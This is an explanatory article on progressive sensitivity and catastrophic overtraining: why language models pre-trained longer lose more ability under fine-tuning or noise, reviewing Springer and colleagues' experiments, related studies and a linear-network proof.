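# Progressive sensitivity: Jacob Springer's account of why overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune

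## The claim and the released models that prompted it

Progressive sensitivity means that the longer a language model is pre-trained, the more a parameter change of fixed size damages it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* to explain a result from fine-tuning copies of a model saved at several points in its pre-training. Although the model kept improving throughout pre-training, the last copy made a worse fine-tuned model than an earlier one.

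Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developers, or others who have downloaded the model, train it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions or answer questions about pictures. The token budget is the number of tokens used in pre-training.

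In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to split a fixed amount of training computation between a bigger model and more text, and arrived at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio doesn't account for what the model costs to run afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers have good reason to train them long past the compute-optimal point. Meta trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. "Overtrained" in the paper's title means trained past the compute-optimal ratio, not overfitted. The pre-training loss, which is the model's error in predicting held-out text, keeps falling, and Springer and colleagues cite a study in which it was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

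Jacob Mitchell Springer, the lead author, is at Carnegie Mellon University, as are four of his seven co-authors: Sachin Goyal, Xiang Yue, Graham Neubig and Aditi Raghunathan. The other three are Kaiyue Wen (Stanford), Tanishq Kumar (Harvard) and Sadhika Malladi (Princeton). *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* was first presented as a spotlight talk at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The workshop abstract called the effect "both fundamental and universal" and predicted that it would grow more severe, on more tasks, as token budgets rose. The paper was later published in the main proceedings of another conference, ICML 2025, with a milder abstract saying that longer pre-training "can" make models harder to fine-tune, which fits the evidence from released models much better. In the body of the ICML paper, Springer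 and colleagues still conjecture that the sensitivity, as distinct from the net decline, is universal.

### Fine-tuning along a single training run

Studying how extra pre-training affects a fine-tuned model requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in training. Few developers publish them. Springer and colleagues used six checkpoints from each of three models whose developers did: OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project.

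| Released model | Token budgets of the six checkpoints | Tokens per parameter at the last one | Decline after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04T, 0.5T, 1.5T, 1.9T, 2.4T, 3.1T | about 3,100 | Yes, reported beyond 2.5T |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08T, 0.5T, 1.9T, 2.5T, 3.1T, 3.9T | about 560 | None reported up to 3T |
| Amber (7B) | 0.12T, 0.31T, 0.75T, 0.94T, 1.1T, 1.3T | about 190 | None named in the paper's summary |

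They fine-tuned every checkpoint in three separate ways. One used the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Another used 200,000 random examples from TULU, a mixture of instruction data. The third was LLaVA, which turns a language model into one that also handles images. It first trains a small adapter between a vision model and the language model, then trains the whole model to follow instructions about pictures.

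The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, matters a great deal here. Springer and colleagues tuned it separately for each checkpoint, trying seven values between 0.000001 and 0.0002 for the instruction data, and kept the one that scored best on the fine-tuning task. The decline therefore can't be explained by a learning rate that happened to suit the earlier checkpoints. The main OLMo-1B results are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

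Each fine-tuned model then got two kinds of score. Fine-tuning-task performance measures how well the model does what it was fine-tuned to do. General performance measures abilities from pre-training that the fine-tuning did not target, using standard benchmarks such as ARC (school science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

Springer and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model, here LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. The usual reference is GPT-4, but a 1B model loses to it so often that differences between checkpoints disappear. The researchers therefore used a reference model with the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data, which scores 50% by definition. This is a sensible fix, but it means that AlpacaEval scores from different graphs of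 theirs cannot be compared.

The OLMo-1B base model improved steadily with more pre-training, but the versions fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3.09T tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the 2.35T checkpoint. This put it back at roughly the level of the 1.5T checkpoint. Springer and colleagues report a similar decline after fine-tuning on TULU.

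The results for LLaVA were more mixed. Scores on the fine-tuning task, averaged over five vision-language tests, kept improving with more pre-training, but general performance suffered. After fine-tuning, the later checkpoint did worse than the earlier one on PIQA. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (which tests working out what a pronoun refers to), the gap between the fine-tuned model and the original widened. A developer who looked only at the vision-language scores would have concluded that the extra pre-training had helped.

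OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline. Springer and colleagues report this result up to 3T tokens, although their list of checkpoints runs to 3.9T. The result appears in the longer preprint but not in the main text of the ICML version, whose introduction describes the phenomenon as emerging consistently across a range of models and tasks. That description is too strong for released models. The preprint's itemized summary of declines includes only OLMo-1B, and Amber appears only in the appendix graphs. *Don't just train for performance*, a coauthor's blog post about the work, limits the trade-off to small, overtrained models, which is about as much as these experiments support.

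### What "harder to fine-tune" means

"Harder to fine-tune" here means that the more heavily a model has been pre-trained, the more ability it loses when its parameters move by a given amount. The parameters still move as readily as before. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch, a given learning rate moved the parameters about equally far regardless of how many tokens the models had been trained on.

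Several neighboring ideas are easy to run together with this one:

- Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a trained model trains further on something else. A single checkpoint is enough to demonstrate it: test, fine-tune, test again.
- Progressive sensitivity is a trend across checkpoints. It holds if the same size of parameter change causes more forgetting in a model with more pre-training behind it.
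- Catastrophic overtraining is a net result, in which more pre-training makes the modified model worse although the unmodified model has improved.
- Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn a new task at all. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning and in small networks that learn one task after another.

The LLaVA result separates the last of these from the rest, since the model learned the new task better and better while its older abilities suffered. The Anthropic-HH result is harder to interpret because the task score fell as well. The model may have lost plasticity, or it may have suffered the same kind of damage as before, if fine-tuning harmed general abilities that it needs to follow instructions. Benchmark scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

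Progressive sensitivity does not by itself produce catastrophic overtraining. Write B(T) for the pre-training loss of the unmodified model after T tokens, and D(T) for the loss that a modification adds. The modified model then has loss B(T) + D(T). Going from a budget T₁ to a larger budget T₂ makes it worse exactly when

D(T₂) − D(T₁) > B(T₁) − B(T₂),

that is, when the added damage from modification exceeds the added gain from pre-training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra tokens lower the base loss by 0.02 while the damage rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The modified model comes out 0.01 worse. Had the damage risen only to 0.06, it would have come out 0.01 better, and the sensitivity would still have grown. Springer and colleagues call the token budget at which the balance first tips the inflection point. (In calculus the term means something else; this is a turning point, the bottom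 of a U-shaped loss curve.) Base models improve more and more slowly as pre-training continues, so even a steady growth in damage can overtake the gain eventually.

In the inequality, D(T) can rise either because the model has become more sensitive or because fine-tuning moved the parameters further. The tuned OLMo-1B results don't distinguish between these explanations, because the learning rate was chosen separately for each checkpoint, so the size of the movement could vary. The results are evidence of catastrophic overtraining, with progressive sensitivity as a proposed cause. Testing that cause requires experiments that hold the size of the parameter change fixed.

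### How much weight six checkpoints can bear

Only one OLMo-1B checkpoint lies beyond the reported turning point, so the decline is in effect a modest difference between two checkpoints from one pre-training run. Averaging over three fine-tuning runs reduces the noise from fine-tuning, but it does not establish whether performance would decline at the same point, or at all, in a second pre-training run of the same model. The 2.5T figure is also approximate, since there is no OLMo-1B checkpoint at that point. If the 2.35T checkpoint is the best of the six, as the account implies, and performance has a single peak, the peak could lie anywhere between the neighboring checkpoints at 1.87T and 3.09T.

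Springer and colleagues themselves raise a second difficulty. Developers lower the learning rate during pre-training, so checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in token count. The direction of this effect is unclear. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, warn that checkpoints from the middle of a run may do worse on later tasks because the learning rate has not fully decreased. That would put the 2.35T checkpoint at a disadvantage and make its better performance more impressive. But *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline to the lowering of the learning rate itself, in which case the token count may explain only part of it.

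The absence of a decline at 7B is also hard to interpret. OLMo-1B had seen about 2,500 tokens per parameter at its turning point. A 7B model trained on 3T tokens has seen about 430, and would need about 17.5T tokens to match the smaller model's ratio. These experiments don't establish that tokens per parameter is the quantity that matters, so 17.5T is not a prediction of where a 7B model would decline. But OLMo-2-7B was never tested at the ratio where OLMo-1B began to decline, so its results don't support the claim and are at most weak evidence against it.

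### Other studies of successive checkpoints

The earliest close comparison predates the paper and found no decline. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints on summarization, question generation, inference and paraphrase detection, and separately on a later version of the TULU instruction data. On tasks the base model could not do, the benefit of fine-tuning grew until about step 424,000 of pre-training (roughly 1.8T tokens), then leveled off. On one of these tasks, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning even though the base model had not visibly improved.

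They did find forgetting: models fine-tuned on classification lost 61% of their performance on generation tasks, averaged over checkpoints. But for transfer between datasets of the same task, they concluded that the amount of pre-training may make no difference, which is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity that always grows. However, their fine-tuning was gentler, with 6,000 examples per task and, for the instruction data, a learning rate of 0.000002, near the bottom of the range that Springer and colleagues tried. If this changed the parameters less, the condition above would put the turning point later, possibly beyond the end of the run, and both sets of results could be right. Springer and colleagues also mention Isik and colleagues (2024), who likewise found that longer pre-training did not degrade translation after fine-tuning.

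Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) directly replicated the result in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU with three random seeds and three learning rates, and ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results as the pre-training token budget grew. They also tested their own method, loss smoothing, which starts by training on the pre-training objective and gradually shifts the weight to the new task, and a simpler variant that mixes in a fixed share of pre-training text throughout. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or rose with more pre-training, and the final checkpoint gave the best TULU score. Longer pre-training did less harm with the simpler variant than with ordinary fine-tuning.

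This is good evidence that the original decline was not caused by one group's fine-tuning code. It shares the original's other weakness, since both groups used checkpoints of the same released model. It also narrows the claim, because the checkpoint that looked damaged under ordinary fine-tuning was the best one under a different procedure. Progressive sensitivity is compatible with that result, because training on old text alongside new penalizes changes that harm old abilities, and so may steer the parameters in less damaging directions. But how hard a checkpoint is to fine-tune then depends on the method as well as the checkpoint. Springer and colleagues had listed replay of old data among the remedies they had not tried.

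*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines the stability of fine-tuning, meaning whether a small disturbance during the run leads to a substantially different final model. Longer pre-training could reduce this stability in OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned for grade-school math problems. This is consistent with growing fragility, but stability is not a measure of how much ability the model loses.

Qi and colleagues avoided the problem of half-finished learning-rate schedules by training a separate 1B model to completion for each token budget from 20 billion to 320 billion. They then further pre-trained each model on 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and fine-tuned it on math problems. Gains on math largely flattened after 80 billion tokens of initial pre-training. On reasoning tasks outside math, some scores fell between 160 and 320 billion tokens. Accuracy by majority vote over sixteen sampled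 answers went from 25.6% to 24.8%, and from 31.6% to 29.9% in models that also received reinforcement learning. But accuracy from a single deterministic answer rose from 23.8% to 25.3% without reinforcement learning, so the decline is small and inconsistent. It begins at around 160 tokens per parameter, well below the 430 at which OLMo-2-7B was still unharmed. This may be because 50 billion tokens of further training modifies a model much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Whatever the reason, no single ratio of tokens to parameters marks the turning point across these models.

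## Controlled experiments with noise and with fine-tuning

To separate the effect of the token budget from that of the learning-rate schedule, Springer and colleagues trained OLMo models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web text. They used token budgets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion, with a separate run for each. In every run, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first tenth of training and then fell to zero along a cosine curve, so all the models finished at the same rate. The 30M models, which supply the main results, cover roughly 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the ratio at which OLMo-1B declined.

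Qi and colleagues measured how misleading an unfinished run can be. They compared 1B models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints from the same points of a 160-billion-token run. At 40 billion tokens, the two base models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After identical fine-tuning, the completed model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, in at least one of sixteen attempts, while the unfinished model solved 9.4%. That gap is much larger than the 2 to 3% gap for OLMo-1B, although the tests are different.

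Running every schedule to the end removes this problem, but it also means that all of the small models go through a full learning rate decay, spread over more steps in the longer runs. The experiments can therefore show that sensitivity grows with the token budget when the learning rate decays completely. They can't show whether it would grow without the decay, which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* holds responsible.

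Springer and colleagues measure damage by perplexity on held-out C4 text. A model learns to predict this kind of text in pre-training, so a rise in perplexity after modification means it has lost some of what it learned. Perplexity also changes smoothly, whereas benchmark accuracy is noisy in models this small. The researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for general performance and acknowledge that other factors may contribute to losses on real tasks.

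Could the choice of perplexity create the trend? If the base model has perplexity P and a modification adds ΔL to its loss, perplexity rises by P(e^ΔL − 1). P falls as pre-training goes on. A growing rise in perplexity therefore requires a growing ΔL, so the choice of scale works against the finding if anything. (The graphs may in fact show loss. The appendix limits them to learning rates that keep "perplexity" below 6, which is implausibly low for a 30M model. The trend is the same either way.)

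### Adding random noise

The simplest test involves no new training at all. Springer and colleagues add a random number to every parameter and measure C4 perplexity again:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ).

Here θ stands for the trained parameters and ε for Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. Σ describes how widely each layer's parameters varied at initialization, and γ sets the overall strength of the noise. The noise is scaled by layer because some layers have much larger parameters than others, so equal noise would overwhelm some layers and barely affect the rest. Scaling to the trained parameters would have let the noise vary with the token budget, but the initial sizes are the same for every budget, so a given γ always means the same amount of noise.

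At each noise strength, the increase in perplexity caused by the noise grew steadily with the token budget. This is the simplest form of progressive sensitivity. The noisy model's perplexity itself followed a U-shaped curve, with the inflection point at a smaller budget when the noise was stronger.

Suppose, for example, that three successive doublings of the token budget lower the base loss by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. If the loss added by noise grows by 0.01 with each doubling, the model with noise still improves every time. If it grows by 0.025, the third doubling makes that model worse, and if it grows by 0.035, the second does too.

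Because random noise is unrelated to any new task, the growing damage can't come from a conflict between old and new data, or from a model running out of room to store both. One uncertainty in the scaling is that the trained parameters may themselves grow or shrink as the budget increases. If they grow, the same noise is relatively weaker in the later models and the test understates the trend; if they shrink, the test overstates it.

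Springer and colleagues also ran the noise test on the 15M and 90M models and on the released OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber checkpoints. The released checkpoints differ in learning rate, so only the small models allow a comparison without this difference.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning moves parameters in directions that suit a task, and those directions could be more or less harmful than random ones. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets and feature six of them in the main text:

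- GSM8K, grade-school math problems
- Starcoder-Python, a sample of 5,000 pieces of code
- SIQA, questions about social situations
- MR, film reviews to label as positive or negative
- RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- TREC, questions to sort by the kind of answer they need

The models are too small to solve math problems, so GSM8K serves only as mathematical text for them to predict. Each model was trained for up to four passes through the data, at 27 learning rates between 0.000004 and 0.006.

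With the learning rate held fixed, the rise in C4 perplexity after fine-tuning grew with the token budget on every dataset, as it had in the noise test. At higher learning rates, the rise was larger and grew faster. At sufficiently high rates, the C4 perplexity of the fine-tuned model was again U-shaped, and the inflection point came earlier as the rate increased. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task sometimes turned upward as well. Springer and colleagues repeated the experiments with other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules and with the 15M and 90M models, but they plotted the growth of the rise in C4 perplexity only for the 30M models.

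This is evidence for progressive sensitivity only if fine-tuning at a given learning rate changes the parameters by the same amount regardless of how long the model was pre-trained. Springer and colleagues give no formal argument for this, but they check it for the 30M models by measuring the straight-line distance between the parameters before and after fine-tuning. The distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pre-training. This is expected with their optimizer, AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. The length of a step therefore depends mostly on the learning rate, even if one model has much steeper gradients than another.

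The fine-tuned models moved only roughly equal distances, so a slight tendency for later models to move further could account for part of the trend. Even two models that move equally far can move in different directions, one hardly affecting performance on C4 text and the other badly damaging it. The noise test is stronger on both points, since the researchers set the size of the change and drew its direction from the same distribution for every model. The two tests complement each other reasonably well, because noise controls the change better and fine-tuning is what developers actually do.

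### What tuning the learning rate changes

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for the new task, as Springer and colleagues did with the released models. If a heavily pre-trained model can learn the task at a lower rate, its weights move less, which may make up for its greater sensitivity. But a rate low enough to protect the old abilities may be too low to learn the task well.

Springer and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes, depending on how the best learning rate changes as the token budget grows. If the rate stays constant, performance on the fine-tuning task and general performance both eventually decline. If it falls slowly, performance on the task may keep improving while general performance declines. If it falls quickly, both improve. They illustrate these cases with hypothetical curves, then report results for the 30M models, with the rate tuned for each model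 and the results averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Dataset | Task perplexity worsens at large budgets | C4 perplexity worsens at large budgets | Matching case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Yes | Yes | Best rate stays constant |
| GSM8K, Starcoder-Python, MR | Not reported | Yes | Best rate falls slowly |
| SIQA | Not reported | Not reported | Best rate falls quickly |
| TREC | Yes | Not reported | None |

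The most striking results are on RTE and TREC, where the later models did worse on the task they were fine-tuned for, even at the best of the 27 learning rates. On GSM8K, Starcoder-Python and MR, the only reported harm was to performance on C4 text. A learning rate below the best one can reduce that harm or delay the inflection point, but it gives a worse task score.

TREC fits none of the three cases. Perhaps its best learning rate fell low enough to protect performance on C4 text, but the weights then changed too little for the model to learn the task. The three cases classify outcomes after the fact and cannot be used to predict how quickly the best rate will fall on a new task. Progressive sensitivity appeared on every dataset when the learning rate was fixed, but the decline that matters to a developer appeared on only some.

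### Other runs that vary the length of pre-training

Choosing the learning rate by task score alone ignores damage to the model's other abilities, so a critic could say that a more careful choice would have avoided the decline. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) address this objection in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by comparing base models at the same fine-tuning loss. For each model, they take all the fine-tuning runs that reach a target loss on the task and keep the one with the lowest pre-training loss.

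They trained models of 20M, 60M and 150M parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of DCLM, another web dataset. For 60M models trained with AdamW, the lowest pre-training loss achievable after fine-tuning often began to rise once the base model's loss had fallen far enough. On code, music text and math questions, this happened as the base loss approached 3.43. The study repeats the result on different data and with a better comparison, but it isn't an independent replication because Springer is a coauthor.

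Qi and colleagues ran the closest independent experiment, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak in every run. They fine-tuned every model on 100,000 math examples at the same learning rate, 0.00001. As the initial training budget grew from 80 to 160 to 320 billion tokens, math accuracy rose from 12.1% to 12.8% to 14.1%. On reasoning tasks outside math, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of sixteen attempts fell from 55.7% to 55.3% to 54.4%. When they added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, this share fell from 65.3% to 64.9% to 62.6%.

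Under progressive sensitivity, we would expect a better task score alongside weaker general performance. The base models had also nearly stopped improving, averaging 51.9%, 52.3% and 52.5% on standard benchmarks, so a small increase in damage could have outweighed the gain. But Qi and colleagues did not measure how far the parameters moved or how much the pre-training loss rose. The 50 billion tokens of further training before fine-tuning included 8 billion of ordinary web text, which probably limited the forgetting. Between 80 and 160 billion training tokens, their 4B model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 13.2% to 26.4% on math and from 23.4% to 26.0% on other tasks, though at only 20 to 40 tokens per parameter the model was barely overtrained.

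Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, approached the question from the side of learning. In more than 450 runs, with base models of 15M to 1B parameters, they trained first on D₁ tokens of web text. In one set of runs they then trained on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics and measured the loss on that new material. The formula that fitted best was

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

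where A, E and the alphas are positive constants. The factor D₁^(−α₁) is the head start from longer pre-training. The exponent of D₂ determines how quickly the second stage lowers the loss, and the term α₃ log D₁ weakens it as D₁ grows. A heavily pre-trained model starts ahead but gains less from each further token. Removing the α₃ term raised the typical prediction error from 0.0016 to 0.0021 on code and from 0.0017 to 0.0031 on mathematics.

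Taken literally, the formula predicts that more initial pre-training makes the final model worse once D₂ exceeds e^(α₁/α₃), because the slope of log(L − E) with respect to log D₁, which is −α₁ + α₃ log D₂, then becomes positive. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in models that they enlarged between the two stages by duplicating layers. The same formula also fitted these models. They enlarged a 15M model and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation was too large to tell whether the crossover occurred. They did not see a crossover when they enlarged a 0.5B model to 1B.

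Their evidence is for shrinking benefit rather than harm. It also concerns loss on the new material, so it is closer to loss of plasticity than to progressive sensitivity. Adding the α₃ term reduced the error of the fit on code from 0.0024 to 0.0014 even when the second stage started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed, so learning-rate decay is unlikely to be the only cause of the slower learning.

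### Is progressive sensitivity universal?

Having found the same pattern with noise and with fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues conjecture that progressive sensitivity is "a universal phenomenon". It can't apply to every possible change of a given size. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that fine-tuning on text close to the pre-training data is just more pre-training, which there is no reason to expect to do growing damage. The conjecture is plausible if limited to random changes and fine-tuning on data reasonably different from the pre-training data.

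Even that version goes well beyond the tests. The controlled models had at most 90 million parameters and all used the same architecture, source of text and optimizer. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning, pruning (removing parameters), model editing (changing particular facts or behaviors) and unlearning (removing particular knowledge) to future work. Pruning doesn't fit the definition neatly, because the size of the change depends on the parameters it removes.

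The optimizer used in pre-training affects how well a model can be fine-tuned. Li and colleagues, including Springer, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, in nearly 600 pre-training runs with models of 30M to 600M parameters. Muon gave the lower pre-training loss at every token budget. But when the researchers fine-tuned 60M models on math questions, Muon gave the better balance of learning and forgetting only at 2.4 billion tokens, the smallest budget they highlight, and AdamW was better at larger budgets. AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in 30M models and at only 10 in 600M models, which is below the compute-optimal ratio.

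These results are relative, so they don't establish that either optimizer avoids progressive sensitivity. They do suggest that the growth in damage doesn't depend on the token budget alone. Watts and colleagues give more direct evidence of this. With an optimizer that penalizes sharpness, they found no such growth on three of their datasets within the token budgets they tried.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides some evidence about reinforcement learning early in pre-training, using successive checkpoints of one model. At 4 billion tokens, two runs that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical training rewards but very different test results. This instability was gone by 10 billion tokens, so more pre-training made reinforcement learning more reliable in this range. However, the comparison doesn't measure forgetting and provides little evidence about heavily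 overtrained models.

The trend may also be specific to language models. In *The Butterfly Effect*, longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models but brought no consistent improvement in language models fine-tuned from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. These experiments measured stability rather than lost ability, so they don't refute the conjecture. But nobody has yet shown that damage grows steadily in vision models, as Springer and colleagues found it does in small language models.

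## The proof in a two-layer linear network

Springer and colleagues also proved versions of progressive sensitivity and catastrophic overtraining in a network simple enough to solve by hand. Both occur because longer pre-training adds learned structure that a later modification can disturb, while each new piece improves the network less than the last.

The network multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by a d × d matrix of parameters, W₂, and then by another, W₁. It has no nonlinear step in between, so it is equivalent to the single matrix W₁W₂. Its pre-training task is to output y = Apre·x for random inputs x, where Apre is a fixed matrix.

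### Learning one feature at a time

Any such matrix acts on its input in three steps: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch of each coordinate by its own factor, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the rotations determine the singular vectors, which are the directions the matrix stretches. Springer and colleagues call the singular values of Apre the pre-training features. If they are 4, 2 and 1, the matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 4, another by a factor of 2, and the third not at all. A network that ignores the first direction therefore makes a much larger error than one that ignores the third, which is still nearly right.

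The pre-training loss is the sum of the squared entries of W₁W₂ − Apre. Rotations don't change this sum, so each feature contributes to it separately. If the network has reached the value s for a feature whose true value is σ, that feature contributes (s − σ)², so a feature still at zero contributes σ². In the example, the loss is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 before any learning, then 5, 1 and 0 after the network has learned one, two and three features.

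Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) and Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) had already worked out the order of learning. If the parameters start close to zero, the network picks up the features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The reason is visible in a growth equation from *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019), which for two layers and a suitable unit of time is

ds/dt = s(σ − s).

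The factor s appears because each layer holds √s and the size of the update to one layer depends on what the other already holds. While s is tiny, it grows roughly like e^(σt), so larger features grow sooner. Starting from 0.001, the features 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final size at times 2.1, 3.8 and 6.9. A feature at exactly zero never grows. Longer pre-training adds features because the network has a second layer. With only one layer, the equation would be ds/dt = σ − s, and all the features would approach their final values in step.

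The clean sequence depends on small initial weights. A survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), describes the same order in a five-layer example and adds that singular values don't change once learned. For a closely related problem, a theorem in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) requires smaller initial weights when neighboring singular values are closer together. Springer and colleagues assume sufficiently small initial weights and examine the network only when it has learned n features and the rest are practically zero, so more pre-training means a larger n.

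### Why noise makes weak features costly

Now add independent Gaussian noise with variance γ² to every parameter. Writing Z₁ and Z₂ for the noise in the two layers, the network becomes

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

The noise averages zero and is independent between layers, so the cross terms drop out of the expected loss and each noise term adds its own squared size. Z₁Z₂ adds d³γ⁴ however long pre-training has lasted. Z₁W₂ and W₁Z₂ each add dγ² times the sum of the learned singular values, because noise in one layer matters only where the other layer has something to multiply it by. The expected loss after noise is therefore

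(sum of σ² over unlearned features) + 2dγ² × (sum of σ over learned features) + d³γ⁴.

Learning one more feature of size σ removes σ² from the first term and adds 2dγ²σ to the second, a net change of (2dγ² − σ)σ. The reduction shrinks with the square of σ and the increase only in proportion to σ, so the increase is larger for features weaker than σ = 2dγ².

With d = 3 and γ² = 0.25, that line is at 1.5. These figures, worked from the formula, leave out the constant d³γ⁴:

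| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss added by noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (σ = 4) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 (σ = 4, 2) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 (σ = 4, 2, 1) | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The damage from noise grows at every step, which is progressive sensitivity. The total falls and then rises, with the inflection point at two features. Doubling γ² moves the dividing line to 3, and the total rises from the first feature onward (17, 19, 21). Stronger noise also made the inflection point come earlier in the small language models.

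Theorem 4.4 states the general result: for some noise strength, there is a point after which every further feature raises the loss. The formal version requires γ² to exceed σ/d for the smallest feature, twice the threshold in the formula above, because unlearned features are only close to zero. If γ² is below σ/2d for the smallest feature (1/6 in the example), the noisy network improves with every feature it learns. Catastrophic overtraining is therefore inevitable only when the noise is strong compared with the weakest feature, though Springer and colleagues describe the theorem as establishing that it is inevitable under random noise.

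The formula also shows that noise does more damage to this network because its parameters have grown. The sum of the learned singular values equals the sum of the squared parameters in each layer. This need not be the cause in a language model. Springer and colleagues trained their small models with weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero at every step, and a transformer has many other ways to become sensitive.

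### Fine-tuning on a related task

For fine-tuning, the network has to learn a second matrix, Aft, with the same singular vectors as Apre but different singular values. The new task thus uses the same directions as the old one at different strengths. Write θ for the product W₁W₂ and θ₀ for its value at the end of pre-training. Fine-tuning minimizes

‖θ − Aft‖² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries. The second term is regularization, a penalty of strength λ that keeps the fine-tuned network close to the pre-trained one.

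Features that pre-training has not reached stay at zero, for the same reason that a feature at zero never starts growing. The learned features move independently of one another. Each ends at the value s that minimizes (s − σft)² + λ(s − σpre)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

s = (σft + λσpre)/(1 + λ).

Without regularization the feature moves all the way to its new value, and with λ = 1 it stops halfway. The pre-training loss rises by ((σft − σpre)/(1 + λ))² for each learned feature. This increase is positive whenever the two values differ, so the total damage from fine-tuning grows with every feature learned (Theorem 4.6). The main text states the theorem for new values larger than the old ones, but the proof requires only that they differ.

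Catastrophic overtraining requires more. Learning the feature had lowered the pre-training loss by σpre², so the final loss rises only if the damage exceeds that amount. Solving for σft gives the condition

σft > (2 + λ)σpre.

With λ = 0, the new task must more than double the feature. Fine-tuning then moves the feature further from its correct value for the old task than it was at zero, so the network would have performed better on the old task if it had never learned the feature. A new task that needs less of a feature can't have this effect, because even shrinking the feature to zero only cancels the gain from learning it. The formal version of Theorem 4.7 assumes a factor of 4 instead of 2, again to leave room for approximation errors.

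This example reuses the pre-training values of 4, 2 and 1, with fine-tuning values of 5, 4.5 and 3. The ratios of fine-tuning to pre-training values are 1.25, 2.25 and 3, which are too small for the formal theorem but large enough for the exact condition. The losses below, calculated from the formulas, are for networks that had learned one, two and three features before fine-tuning.

| λ | Final pre-training loss | Fine-tuning-task loss | Inflection point |
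|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8.25, 11.25 | 29.25, 9, 0 | 1 feature |
| 0.5 | 5.44, 4.22, 5.0 | 29.36, 9.81, 1.25 | 2 features |
| 2 | 5.11, 1.81, 1.25 | 29.69, 12.22, 5.0 | None |

Raising λ to 0.5 postpones the inflection point by one feature, but it also raises the three-feature network's loss on the new task from 0 to 1.25. Theorem 4.7 generalizes both results.

Two inequalities in the formal statement, Theorem A.25, are reversed in the second version of the preprint, which Springer and colleagues posted on 28 March 2025. As printed, the loss rises before the mismatched features instead of after them, and stronger regularization makes the inflection point come earlier. The main text states both relationships correctly, and the example above agrees with it. The proof's conclusion repeats the second error, although the calculation leading to that conclusion supports the main text.

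### Is the decline inevitable?

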